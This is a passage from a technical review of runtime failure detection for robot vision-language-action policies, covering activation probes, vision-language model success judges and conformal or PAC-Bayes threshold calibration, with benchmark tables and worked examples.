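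The full monitor increased prediction time from 136 to 139 milliseconds for X-VLA and from 77 to 78 milliseconds for π0.5. Preparing LLMD took about an hour for one task, and it requires the fine-tuning data, which a team using somebody else's policy may not have. Neither score is likely to rise if the policy stops smoothly halfway through a task or carries out a different instruction from the one it received. Seligmann and colleagues suggest adding a vision-language model to catch such failures.

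## Monitors that read the policy's activations or watch the video

Consistency and novelty scores measure how far a rollout departs from successful ones, whether or not the departure leads to failure. A team that has also recorded failures can train a small classifier, called a probe, to estimate from the policy's internal activations whether a rollout is failing. A vision-language model (VLM) can use the video and the written instruction to classify whether the task succeeded, without access to the policy.

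### How a probe learns from successes and failures

A VLA passes its input through a stack of layers, and each layer outputs lists of numbers called activations or hidden states. At every prediction, the monitor copies one layer's activations without changing the policy, usually averages them into a single vector $e_t$, and feeds that vector to the probe, which returns a failure score.

*SAFE* (2025) uses the final layer, just before the policy turns its activations into actions, and compares two small probes. One is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain network $g$ that scores each step separately. The monitor adds up these scores over the rollout:

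$$s_t = \sum_{\tau=1}^{t} \sigma\big(g(e_\tau)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training pushes the sum towards $t$ in failed rollouts and towards 0 in successful ones. The other probe is an LSTM, a network that carries memory from one step to the next.

Both probes need only the outcome of each rollout as a label, so nobody has to mark when a failure began. They do need many failed rollouts, though. The tests on a real arm used 30 successes and 30 failures for each of 13 tasks.

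Probes add little running time because the policy has already computed the activations. SAFE added less than a millisecond per prediction. Drawing ten action samples instead of one, as some consistency scores require, made π0 1.52 times slower and a related policy, π0-FAST, 2.21 times slower.

### Testing a probe on tasks it has not seen

A VLA can attempt many tasks, and collecting failures for each one would be impractical, so *SAFE* trained each probe on some tasks and tested it on others. It held out three random tasks from LIBERO-10, a set of ten long simulated household tasks, and one task per robot from SimplerEnv, which simulates two kinds of robot with four tasks each. The table gives AUROCs for the MLP.

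| Policy and benchmark | SAFE, seen tasks | SAFE, unseen tasks | Best other score, unseen tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.727 | 0.735 | 0.695 (cosine distance) |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | 0.901 | 0.804 | 0.853 (STAC) |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 0.735 | 0.733 | 0.752 (variance of gripper commands) |
| π0, SimplerEnv | 0.895 | 0.848 | 0.747 (logpZO) |
| Average | 0.814 | 0.780 | 0.739 (cosine distance) |

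SAFE's average lead of about 4 points comes from the first and last settings. In the other two, a score computed from ten sampled actions per prediction did better. The probe's advantages are that it was never far behind and needs almost no compute to run, while the distance scores were erratic. On SimplerEnv, the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.884 on seen tasks but only 0.528 on unseen ones.

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) found the same contrast in *Progress Probes P²*, which compared monitors for π0.5 on six tasks from another simulated benchmark, VLABench. They trained the monitors on three tasks, tested them on the other three and repeated this for all 20 possible splits. SAFE's MLP had an AUROC of 0.930 when it trained on all six tasks and 0.896 on unseen tasks. The AUROC of logpZO, which learns only from successes, fell from 0.904 to 0.634.

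"Unseen" here means unseen by the probe. The policies that *SAFE* tested on LIBERO-10 had all been fine-tuned on that benchmark, so these results show that one probe can cover many tasks the policy was trained on. They are weaker evidence of how a probe would perform on a task that is also new to the policy.

The MLP's score accumulates over the rollout, so some of its AUROC could come from failed rollouts being longer. The LSTM's score doesn't accumulate this way, and its average AUROC on unseen tasks was nearly as high, at 0.770.

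### Finding the failing steps without marking them

Giving every step of a failed rollout the label "failure" mislabels much of the data. If a robot picks up a carrot correctly and then drops it beside the bowl, the probe learns that the correct grasp was a failure too. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, replaced these step labels with two training rules, which still use only the outcome of each rollout:

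1. The highest score in a failed rollout must exceed the highest score in a successful one by a set margin.
2. Within a failed rollout, the average score after the sharpest rise must exceed the average before it by a set margin.

Suppose a failed rollout scores 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.8, a successful one scores 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, and both margins are 0.4. The peaks differ by 0.5, which satisfies the first rule. The failed rollout's sharpest rise is from 0.2 to 0.7, so the second rule compares its average from the fourth step on, 0.75, with its average before that, 0.13. The difference exceeds the margin, so training would not change these scores. A failed rollout that scored 0.8 throughout would satisfy the first rule but not the second.

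A score could satisfy both rules without detecting anything about the scene if it jumped once a rollout had lasted longer than every successful one. Park and colleagues have some evidence that their score doesn't work this way. Their alarms came close to the failure onsets that people had marked by hand, and training with those onsets instead of the sharpest rise gave comparable results.

One study tested its detector on OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, using LIBERO-10, VLABench and a real arm, with some tasks held out. The detector beat the best earlier classifier by up to 11.7% in balanced accuracy. That gain came from the most favourable setting, so the average gain should be smaller. The detector also beat a VLM-based monitor by 13.1% in accuracy and ran more than 2,000 times faster.

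### Predicting progress from successful demonstrations

Failures can be expensive to collect, and a probe can do without them if it predicts something other than failure. Bhardwaj and colleagues trained a linear probe, which is just a weighted sum of the activations, to estimate how much of the task remains. In a successful demonstration of length $T$, the label at step $t$ is $1 - t/T$, so it falls from 1 to 0 and requires no human labelling. The failure score is the gap between the probe's estimate $\hat\zeta$ and the value expected at that time in a success of average length $\mu_T$:

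$$s_t = \hat\zeta(o_t) - \left(1 - \frac{t}{\mu_T}\right)$$

Suppose an average success takes 200 steps. At step 100 half the task should remain, but the robot is still trying to pick up the mug and the probe estimates that 80% remains. The score is then 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3.

Because this formula includes elapsed time, it can cause both false alarms and missed failures. A robot that finishes successfully at step 260 also ends with a score of 0.3, because the probe's estimate is 0 and the expected value has dropped to −0.3. A monitor with a threshold below 0.3 would flag this slow success. The monitor can miss a failure when the gripper closes on nothing and the arm continues to the plate at the normal pace. If the activations follow the arm's motion and not the missing mug, the estimate stays close to the expected value and no alarm goes off.

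The probe used 300 demonstrations, 50 for each of the six VLABench tasks. The test set contained 600 rollouts, half of them failures. Bhardwaj and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.788 in simulation and 0.78 on six real tasks, and say this matches or exceeds competitors including SAFE. This seems to conflict with the 0.930 they measured for SAFE's MLP on the simulated tasks, unless the 0.788 refers to a different measure. However, SAFE also had 300 failed rollouts to learn from, so the progress probe may still be the better choice for a team that has no failed rollouts.

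### Changed scenes and reworded instructions

A probe learns to recognize failure from activations recorded under the conditions of its training rollouts. Clutter, new lighting or a reworded instruction changes the activations even when the robot is doing well, so the alarm threshold may no longer fit. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tried to prepare the probe for such changes. They reran the policy after adding distracting objects to the scene or rewording the instruction, without changing the task, and added the new rollouts to the data used to train the probe and set its threshold.

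They then tested SAFE with and without the extra rollouts under changed conditions, at nine alarm settings from cautious to sensitive. Their "ROC-AUC" is the area under only the part of the ROC curve that these settings cover. A monitor that always raises an alarm scores 0 on this measure and 0.5 on the ordinary AUROC, so the low values below do not mean the probe did worse than chance.

| | π0, simulated | OpenVLA, simulated | π0, real arm | π0-FAST, real arm |
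| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Area, SAFE | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.55 |
| Area, SAFECAST | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| F1, SAFE | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| F1, SAFECAST | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| F1, alarm on every rollout | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.77 |

The extra rollouts helped in all four settings. But for π0 on the real arm, raising an alarm on every rollout gives a higher F1-score than either probe. This is partly because the F1-score doesn't count successful rollouts that correctly raise no alarm, but the probes also missed many failures. Constant alarms have an F1 of 0.73, which implies that about 58% of the rollouts failed. At that failure rate, SAFE's F1 of 0.41 is only possible with a TPR below 45%, so it missed most failures at a typical setting. The same calculation gives SAFECAST a TPR of at most 64%.

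Some of the improvement may come from having more data of any kind. For π0 in simulation, the original training set contained only 16 failures, and the changed scenes and wordings added 15 more. Rajaprakash and colleagues warn that performance may still drop under changes unlike the ones they added. Their most useful recipe in practice may be to train the probe entirely in simulation and use real rollouts only to set its threshold. This probe did better than one trained and calibrated on the smaller set of real data.

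### Sparse features that explain the alarm

SAFE and its successors return a single number, which doesn't show what went wrong. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) introduces MIND, a monitor that identifies the internal signals behind an alarm.

Individual activations are hard to interpret because each one mixes parts of many quantities. MIND separates them with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds each activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few learned directions. It has more directions than $x$ has numbers, and its training minimises

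$$\lVert x - \hat x \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i \alpha_i(x)$$

where $\hat x$ is the rebuilt vector and $\alpha_i$ is the strength of direction $i$, which is never negative. The first term rewards accuracy. The second pushes most strengths to zero, so each direction tends to stand for one thing.

A fixed rule then matches these directions, called features, to a prepared list of concepts such as "gripper near the bowl" or "gripper closing next". A feature gets a name only if the concept is true nearly every time the feature is active, and the name must also hold on rollouts not used to choose it. For names that describe a decision, Ahmed and colleagues also forced the feature to a high value while the robot ran. In OpenVLA, for 12 of 14 motion concepts, this raised the share of steps on which the arm moved in the named direction from at most 25% to at least 92%.

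For each named feature, the monitor records whether it is active, how often it has been active over three recent time windows, and how often it switches on and off. A logistic model combines these measurements into a failure score, a weighted sum that splits exactly into each feature's contribution. Suppose the gripper closes short of a bowl. If "gripper closing next" was active while "gripper near the bowl" was not, the monitor can report that the policy closed the gripper too early. A camera image alone could not distinguish this from an error in the policy's estimate of where the bowl was.

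MIND needs more detailed labels than SAFE. Someone has to divide the task into phases, such as "bowl grasped", and a simulator or an automatic labeller has to detect them. MIND marks a failure as starting when the robot last drops the object, or when a set share of successful rollouts have reached the phase that the failed rollout never reaches, whichever comes first. It leaves a failed rollout's steps before that point out of the training data, which avoids the mislabelling that Park and colleagues criticised.

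On π0.5 in simulation, the named features gave an AUROC of 0.991, compared with 0.988 for the full activations, and half as many false alarms. Because the AUROC barely improved, the reasons to use the features are that they explain failures and raise fewer false alarms. Ahmed and colleagues ran the monitor on a physical robot controlled by π0.5 and report that changes in the features helped to detect and explain failures there too.

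### A probe with an AUROC of 0.972 and three warnings per episode

Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, asked whether a probe can detect the steps just before a failure. They ran OpenVLA on five LIBERO-10 tasks, 20 times each, first with normal images and then with a black rectangle covering part of the view. The rectangle cut the success rate from 57% to 17%.

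They recorded activations from layers 8, 10 and 16 of the policy's 32 layers and trained a logistic probe on the data with the rectangle. The probe learned to distinguish the last 20 steps before a failure from much earlier steps and from successful episodes. The evaluation used a window of 15 steps. They compared the probe with action disagreement, a score that measures how much the policy's actions vary across several slightly altered copies of the current image.

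| Result for the layer-16 probe or its comparison | Value | What the figure measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AUROC of the probe, black rectangle | 0.972 | Ranking of steps within failed episodes |
| AUROC of action disagreement, black rectangle | 0.496 | The same ranking |
| AUROC of the probe, shifted camera image | 0.689 | The same ranking, without retraining |
| Warnings with normal images | 3.32 per episode | How often the score passes a threshold |

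The AUROC in the first row only compares steps inside failed episodes, so a probe can rank those steps almost perfectly and still raise three warnings in an undisturbed episode. It measures how often the last 15 steps before a failure score higher than the earlier ones, not whether the steps of an undisturbed episode score low.

The threshold explains most of the rest. Mahato and Ren set it at the 95th percentile of the scores from the undisturbed episodes, so 5% of the steps in those episodes exceed it by definition, however good the probe is. A warning starts after two such steps in a row and lasts three steps. Since warnings were active for 2.63% of the time, an average episode must have had about 380 steps, of which about 19 exceeded the threshold. If those 19 steps come in short runs, they can easily produce three warnings. To get fewer warnings, a team would have to raise the threshold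 and miss more failures.

The rarity of the steps before a failure makes this worse. Suppose a failed episode has 400 steps and 16 of them fall in the window. A threshold that catches 15 of the 16 and wrongly flags 5% of the others produces 19 false detections, so fewer than half of the flagged steps are in the window. The same problem shows in Mahato and Ren's area under the precision–recall curve, which was 0.352, far above the roughly 0.04 that random scores would get but well short of a reliable alarm.

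The 3.32 figure is not a false-positive rate, because some of the warnings may have been correct. The paper calls episodes "clean" if their images are normal, and OpenVLA failed 43 of 100 of these in the ordinary run. The threshold also comes from the same episodes in which the warnings were counted, so Mahato and Ren present the figure as a calibration check.

The score fell from 0.972 to 0.689 because the probe had learned from images with a black rectangle, while the camera shift moves the whole image. The lower score is still above chance, so the probe detects more than the rectangle, but it could be responding to poor image quality in general or to how far the task has advanced. A third change, to the colours, caused no failures, so it could not test the probe.

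Mahato and Ren acknowledge that the 0.972 AUROC proves little. The training and test episodes used the same tasks, starting positions and random seed, so the probe may have scored well by matching test episodes to near-copies in its training data. In a side experiment, the robot paused whenever a warning was active, which changed how the episodes unfolded, and the AUROC fell to 0.815. The drop is consistent with the original figure depending on matching episodes, although the pauses themselves could also have disturbed the activations.

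The failure times are uncertain too. Software marked them with simple rules, such as a held object falling more than a set distance, and nobody checked the results. If no rule applied, the failure time was the time limit. In those episodes the window is always the final 15 steps, so a probe that detected only elapsed time would rank their steps perfectly. The study covered one version of one policy and only three of its layers. Before anyone treats the probe as a predictor, Mahato and Ren call for tests with new starting positions and seeds, and for a comparison with a monitor that sees only the images.

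### Asking a vision-language model whether the task succeeded

Each probe works with only one policy, and a team that uses a policy through somebody else's service may not be able to read its activations. A VLM avoids both problems because it uses the video recording instead. Robotics teams already use such models to reward policies in training, to filter data and to decide when a robot should retry.

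*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested how reliable these judgements are. It contains 2,197 robot attempts from 14 public sources, 12 real and 2 simulated, with the outcome labels each source supplied. Three-quarters of the failures happened naturally. In the rest, someone staged the mistake or altered the recording afterwards. Each of 13 detectors received the task instruction and either a video or 32 still frames, then judged whether the attempt had succeeded. Where a source had only the first and last frames, the detectors received those.

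| Detector | Type | Mean balanced accuracy | On contact-rich assembly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | General | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | General | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | General | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o | General | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking | General | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Guardian | Failure specialist | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| RoboReward-8B | Failure specialist | 0.62 | 0.50 |
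| Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0 | Robotics | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| ViFailback-8B | Failure specialist | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| HY-Embodied-0.5 | Robotics | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B-Thinking | General | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| RoboFAC-7B | Failure specialist | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| FailSense-Calvin-3B | Failure specialist | 0.50 | 0.49 |

The best model scored 0.77 and was wrong about one time in four. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Gemini 3 Flash from 2025, so newer models could score higher.

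Accuracy depended heavily on how clearly the camera could show the outcome. Gemma reached 0.95 on one set of ordinary tabletop tasks, but on assembly tasks with pegs, bolts and connectors, no model in this comparison exceeded 0.60, and the average was 0.52. The visible difference between a fully seated peg and a partly seated one may cover only a few dozen pixels, and the fingers often hide it. Some of the sources also recorded force or sound, which might settle such cases, but the benchmark uses only images.

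#### Why the specialists did worse

All five models trained specifically to detect failures scored below every general model except the smallest. They also scored below the models they were built from. The drop was large for RoboReward-8B (from 0.675 to 0.619) and ViFailback-8B (from 0.675 to 0.587). It was negligible for Guardian (from 0.629 to 0.627), but Guardian's average includes two sources from its own developers. Without those, Guardian scored 0.596 and its base model 0.639.

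A high published accuracy can hide a high false-alarm rate, as it did for RoboFAC-7B. Its developers reported 80.6% accuracy on a test set in which 79.7% of the attempts were failures, so a model that always answered "failure" would have done almost as well. On a balanced sample from the same source, Navasardyan and colleagues found that RoboFAC-7B labelled all 30 failures and 28 of the 30 successes as failures.

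#### A lean towards "success"

RoboFAC and ViFailback nearly always answered "failure", but the more capable models seem to favor "success". Navasardyan and colleagues read some of the reasoning Gemma wrote before its wrong answers. Gemma often identified the doubtful point, such as whether a toy was inside a drawer or just at its edge, and then answered "success" without resolving it. In one recording, an apple fell on the way to a bowl, but Gemma described it as clearly visible inside the bowl. In another, grapes appeared to be in the gripper from one camera's view, while two other cameras showed them on the table, and Gemma again answered "success".

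This was an informal reading of one model's errors, so it cannot establish how common the bias is. If it is common, monitors will miss failures by wrongly labeling them "success". More reasoning may not fix this, as Gemma's reasoning averaged 1,868 characters for wrong answers and 1,464 for right ones, perhaps because difficult cases prompt more reasoning.

#### Cropping the image

Cropping helped more. Navasardyan and colleagues showed a model four frames from the attempt and asked it to draw a rectangle around the area that would decide the outcome. A second query then judged the attempt from the cropped images. With Gemini 3 Flash in both roles, mean balanced accuracy rose from 0.773 to 0.797. The crop corrected 223 answers but made 160 correct ones wrong. One simulated source gained 10.7 points, while a source of real bin-picking rollouts lost 4.5. Assembly rose only from 0.567 to 0.591,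 since enlarging the view doesn't reveal a contact that the fingers hide.

A majority vote of the three best models brought a similar gain, from 0.76 for the best model alone to 0.78, at roughly three times the cost.

### From judging a finished attempt to monitoring a running one

*FailBench* judges completed attempts, so it cannot show how early a VLM would raise an alarm or whether the alarm could come before the damage. Halfway through a normal rollout, the mug is not yet on the shelf and the correct answer to "has the task succeeded?" is "no", so a runtime monitor has to detect whether the robot is making progress instead. *FailBench* does not test this. The cropping method would also need adapting, because its four frames span the whole attempt. The VLM in Agia and colleagues' Sentinel system does judge unfinished rollouts.

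Asking repeatedly also raises the share of successful rollouts with at least one false alarm, as with any monitor that checks many times. Requiring two bad answers in a row before raising an alarm would reduce that share but delay alarms for real failures.

Delay is the other main drawback. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that their progress probe was 5 to 20,000 times faster than monitors that use an external model. They measured 0.12 milliseconds for SAFE's MLP. A model 20,000 times slower would take 2.4 seconds, during which the robot keeps moving.

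The worst-case delay is the interval between queries plus the time to answer. If the monitor sends a query every 2 seconds and each answer takes 2.4 seconds, a mug that slips just after a query can lie on the table for 4.4 seconds before the alarm. That delay may be acceptable for a robot that would otherwise repeat a failed grasp until a 50-second time limit, but it is far too long to stop a hand from knocking over a glass. At one query every 2 seconds, a 50-second rollout takes 25 queries, each with several images, and cropping doubles the number. A probe checks the same rollout at every prediction and uses a few milliseconds of computing in total.

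## Setting the alarm threshold

Each of these monitors produces a score, and the team must choose the threshold above which the alarm sounds. Teams that have only successful rollouts usually use conformal calibration, which sets the threshold from the ranked scores of those rollouts. This bounds the false-positive rate for any score, even one that detects failures poorly.

### From ranked scores to a threshold

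1. Run the finished policy under the conditions of use and keep M successful rollouts.
2. Reduce each rollout to one number: its highest score, or its final total if the score is a running sum like STAC's.
3. Choose δ, the highest acceptable false-positive rate.
4. Sort the M numbers from lowest to highest and take the one at rank $k = \lceil (M+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up.
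5. Raise the alarm whenever the score of a new rollout exceeds that number.

Agia and colleagues collected 50 successful rollouts for each simulated task. With M = 50 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 51 × 0.95 = 48.45, which rounds up to 49, so the threshold is the second highest of the 50 numbers. A new successful rollout of the same kind then has at most a 5% chance of triggering an alarm at any point.

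The proof assumes only that the rollouts are exchangeable, meaning that if the new successful rollout joins the 50 old ones, every order of the 51 is equally likely. Its score is therefore equally likely to have any rank among the 51. It causes a false alarm only if it exceeds the 49th-lowest old score, which puts it in the top two of the 51 and has probability 2/51, or 3.9%. A threshold at the 48th-lowest score would give 3/51, or 5.9%, which is too high. In general, a threshold at rank $k$ of $M$ old scores gives a probability of $(M+1-k)/(M+1)$, and the formula gives the lowest rank that keeps this at or below δ. Ties only make false alarms rarer, since a score equal to the threshold doesn't trigger the alarm.

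The proof holds even though consecutive steps of a rollout are strongly related, because each rollout contributes only one number, its highest score. A score passes the threshold at some step only if its highest value does. A running sum of distances never falls, so its highest value is the final one.

### How many successful rollouts it takes

The highest threshold this method can set is the largest of the M numbers, and a new success exceeds it with probability 1/(M+1). A 5% bound therefore needs at least 19 successful rollouts. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses 19 per task, so each task's threshold is the highest score in its 19 rollouts. With 10 rollouts, the lowest available bound is 1/11, or about 9%. For a 5% bound, the formula would give the 11th of 10 numbers, which doesn't exist.

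Software will still return a 95th percentile for 10 numbers. A common default places it between the 9th and 10th smallest, so a new successful rollout has a 9 to 18% chance (1/11 to 2/11) of exceeding it, instead of the intended 5%. With 50 rollouts, the same default places it between the 47th and 48th, and the chance is still 6 to 8%. The "+1" in the formula corrects for this by counting the new rollout as one of the group.

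Smaller values of δ need more data. In the *RESCUE* simulations, stopping and restarting no longer helped once a detector that caught every failure also interrupted about 2.0 to 3.3% of the successes. A team that wants to guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most 2% needs at least 49 successful rollouts.

No value of δ suits every task. Xu and colleagues increased it from 0.01 to 0.20 for the RND score. Weighted accuracy rose steadily from 0.62 to 0.76 on the nut task under familiar conditions, but fell from 0.90 to 0.79 on the hammer task with a shifted camera. They recommend choosing δ based on the consequences of a false alarm. For a robot that succeeds 160 times a day, δ = 0.05 allows an average of eight false alarms daily.

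### Per-rollout and per-step thresholds

Pooling the scores from every step of every successful rollout provides far more data for setting the threshold, but if the threshold is the pool's 95th percentile, the 5% false alarm rate applies to steps rather than to whole rollouts. A successful rollout with 30 checks will therefore average 1.5 false alarms. Mahato and Ren's probe, which used a threshold of this kind, gave 3.32 warnings per undisturbed episode.

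*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* compares three ways of setting thresholds for its two scores. The first is a constant threshold based on the highest score in each rollout, as in the procedure above. The second is a band, explained below, that varies over time but still covers whole rollouts. The third takes a separate percentile of the calibration scores at each time step.

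| Threshold | Bounds false alarms per rollout? | TPR | TNR | Detection time (share of maximum length) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant | Yes | 59% | 87% | 0.45 |
| Band | Yes | 72% | 84% | 0.47 |
| Separate percentile at each step | No | 91% | 65% | 0.30 |

The per-step method caught the most failures and raised the earliest alarms, but it also flagged the most successful rollouts. It was tolerable only because both scores had to pass their thresholds to raise an alarm. When either score alone was enough, it flagged 95% of successful rollouts.

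The two bounded methods also exceeded their targets, with FPRs of 13% and 16% averaged over values of δ from 0.01 to 0.10. The tests included changed scenes, which the bound doesn't cover, and the two physical tasks had only 10 calibration rollouts each, too few for any δ below 0.09. The team also trained its RND network on the same rollouts that it used for calibration. A network usually makes smaller errors on data it has trained on, so the threshold comes out too low for new rollouts. The team acknowledges that the proof requires separate sets but reports that sharing one worked well in practice.

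### A threshold that changes during the rollout

Suppose a score is normally about 1 while a hand approaches a mug and about 5 while it grasps. A constant threshold has to be above 5, so it misses a score of 4 during the approach, although no successful rollout ever scored that high there. The time-varying band in FAIL-Detect, the framework by Xu and colleagues, solves this:

1. Split the successful rollouts into two groups.
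2. From the first group, calculate the mean score $\mu_t$ at each time $t$ and a typical spread $s_t$. One version of the spread is the largest distance from the mean at that time, after leaving out the most extreme rollouts.
3. For each rollout in the second group, find the largest value of $(\text{score}_t - \mu_t)/s_t$ over the whole rollout.
4. Take the $1-\delta$ quantile of these values, $h$, and set the threshold at $\mu_t + h\,s_t$.

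If the spread is 0.5 during the approach and 1 during the grasp, and $h$ is 2, the threshold is 2 during the approach and 7 during the grasp. The score of 4 now triggers an alarm. (The published formula for step 3 subtracts the score from the mean, which would measure drops below the mean. An upper threshold needs the subtraction the other way round.)

The band is equivalent to a constant threshold, $h$, on a rescaled score, so the ranking proof applies to it too. The proof requires splitting the rollouts because the new rollout is not used to calculate the mean and spread, and the rollouts it is ranked against must not be either.

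Splitting the successful rollouts between the mean and the width leaves few for either on a physical robot. Xu and colleagues had 269 successes for the mean and 629 for the width on the simulated nut task, but only 4 to 7 for the mean and 10 to 23 for the width on the physical robot. With 10 rollouts, the false-alarm bound can't go below 9%, and with 23 it can't go below 4%. Step 4 of their published procedure also takes a plain quantile without the "+1" correction, which matters most with samples this small.

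A band also relies on rollouts reaching each stage at roughly the same time. If a slow robot reaches the mug five seconds late, its normal grasping score of 5 comes after the threshold has dropped. This may be one reason a band sometimes made STAC less accurate. A band works best on tasks where successful rollouts closely resemble one another.

### The luck of the calibration set

The 5% bound holds on average over all the calibration sets a team might have collected. Any one set can have unusually low scores, and the resulting threshold will then give too many false alarms for as long as the monitor is in use. Agia and colleagues make this point about their own simulated tests, where STAC's FPR under familiar conditions ranged from 3 to 7%.

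If rollouts are independent and scores never tie, the binomial distribution gives the size of this risk.

| Successful rollouts | Threshold | Average FPR | Chance that the true FPR is above 5% | Chance that it is above 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | Highest | 9.1% | 60% | 35% |
| 19 | Highest | 5.0% | 38% | 14% |
| 50 | 49th | 3.9% | 28% | 3% |
| 100 | 96th | 5.0% | 44% | 2% |

More calibration rollouts mainly make large errors less likely. With 100 rollouts, the true FPR is still above 5% almost half the time, but seldom by much. The surgical study calibrated on 19 rollouts for each of four tasks, so there is about a 44% chance that at least one task has a true FPR above 10%. It tested on 20 successful rollouts per task, which is too few to detect such an error reliably.

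A higher threshold gives a team more certainty that the true FPR is within its target, but the monitor then misses more failures. Setting the threshold at the highest score from 59 successful rollouts keeps the true FPR at or below 5% for 95% of calibration sets, because 0.95<sup>59</sup> is just under 0.05.

*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) splits its successful rollouts in half at random 32 times, sets a threshold on one half each time, and uses the mean of the 32 thresholds. Averaging makes the result depend less on any one split, but all 32 thresholds come from the same pool of rollouts, so an unrepresentative pool still gives a poor threshold. In addition, the ranking proof covers a single ranked score and doesn't automatically extend to an average of several.

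### PAC-Bayes bounds on both kinds of error

*Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (Farid, Snyder and colleagues, 2022) showed the same problem on a toy example. Conformal calibration met its 5% target on average, but many of the individual predictors it produced exceeded the target. The paper instead uses PAC-Bayes theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"), which gives a bound that holds for nearly all training sets.

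Their failure predictor is a neural network that takes in camera or depth images. Instead of fixing its weights, they learn a probability distribution over the weights and draw a network from it. They begin with a distribution learned from one set of environments (the prior), then adjust it on a second set of N environments. With probability at least $1-\delta'$ over the choice of that second set,

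$$\text{true error} \;\le\; \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL} + \ln\!\big(2\sqrt{N}/\delta'\big)}{2N}}$$

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the adjusted distribution and the prior, so the bound gets looser the more the predictor adapts to the second set. The last term is the margin added so that the bound holds with high confidence. Even with no adaptation, and $\delta' = 0.01$, it is 27 percentage points for 50 environments and 2.2 points for 10,000.

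Farid and colleagues therefore trained on two sets of 10,000 simulated environments for a drone avoiding obstacles and two sets of 5,000 for an arm grasping mugs. The error in this table is the share of all rollouts that were either missed failures or false alarms.

| Test | Policy's failure rate | Bound on the error | Error in simulation | Errors on the physical robot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
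| Drone, ordinary obstacles | 25.3% | 12.8% | 10.1% | 1 of 15 |
| Drone, hidden obstacles | 51.4% | 15.4% | 12.5% | 2 of 15 |
| Arm, best policy | 12.4% | 8.7% | 5.8% | 2 of 30 |
| Arm, middle policy | 22.3% | 13.0% | 10.1% | 4 of 30 |
| Arm, worst policy | 48.5% | 14.2% | 11.8% | 4 of 30 |

The bounds are close to the measured errors, but total error, like accuracy, can look good because failures are rare. Never raising an alarm would give an error of 12.4% for the best arm policy, so a guarantee of 8.7% isn't much of an improvement. Farid and colleagues also derive separate bounds on the FNR and FPR, and the designer can set a weight to choose which error training reduces more.

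The drone needs half a second to stop, so its predictor must warn of a failure at least that far ahead. The predictor caught all 11 failures in the physical tests, but with so few failures the true false negative rate could be as high as 24% (the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval). The formal bounds apply to new environments like the simulated ones, and the physical tests only check informally whether they also hold for the real drone.

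A team that only needs to limit false alarms can get the same kind of guarantee from far less data, just 59 successful rollouts. PAC-Bayes makes more sense for a team that trains its predictor in simulation and wants bounds on both error rates. Even then, a team with 20,000 labelled rollouts could hold back a few thousand and measure the FNR and FPR directly.

### Bounding missed failures

Calibrating the threshold on successful rollouts doesn't limit missed failures. A monitor that returned random numbers would meet the 5% bound on false alarms but miss about 95% of failures. To limit missed failures, a team has to rank the scores of failed rollouts.

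Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2023) did this for a driver-warning system and a grasping robot in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*. Their method predicts what will happen next, scores how safe that outcome looks, and compares the score with scores from past cases that turned out unsafe. The proof is the same as before, except that it assumes the new case is exchangeable with past failures.

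For a monitor whose score rises with danger, the team takes the highest score from each of K failed rollouts and sets the threshold just below the lowest of these K scores. A new failure's highest score falls below all K with probability 1/(K+1), so 19 failures are enough to limit misses to 5%. A single failure that hardly raised the score can therefore lower the threshold a lot. The team should also leave out scores recorded after the damage, or the bound will count alarms that came too late to help.

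Luo and colleagues recommend about 30 unsafe examples for a 5% bound on the miss rate and used about 50 in most of their experiments. They report false-positive rates below 1% in many set-ups. They also prove that if a method relies only on the ranking of scores, its false-positive rate can't be lower than $1-(K+1)\varepsilon$, where K is the number of unsafe examples and ε is the target miss rate. With nine unsafe examples and a 5% target, the monitor would have to flag at least half of the safe cases.

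The limits on false alarms and misses can conflict. Suppose the 49th of 50 successful rollouts, ranked from lowest to highest peak score, peaked at 0.75, and the lowest-scoring of 19 failures peaked at 0.60. A threshold of 0.75 limits false alarms to 5% but puts no limit on misses. A threshold just below 0.60 limits misses to 5%, but if 12 of the 50 successes went above it, about a quarter of all successes will trigger an alarm. No threshold satisfies both limits, and more calibration data won't help if the scores really overlap. The team has to accept more misses, accept more false alarms, or find a better score.

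The bound on misses also holds only for failures like those in the calibration set. If all 19 were dropped mugs, the bound does not cover spilled coffee. Failures can be correlated as well. Luo and colleagues point out that the guarantee may satisfy a driver who will face one dangerous situation in a lifetime, but is less reassuring to a company with a large fleet, because many of its cars could fail to give a warning at the same time.

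### When conditions change

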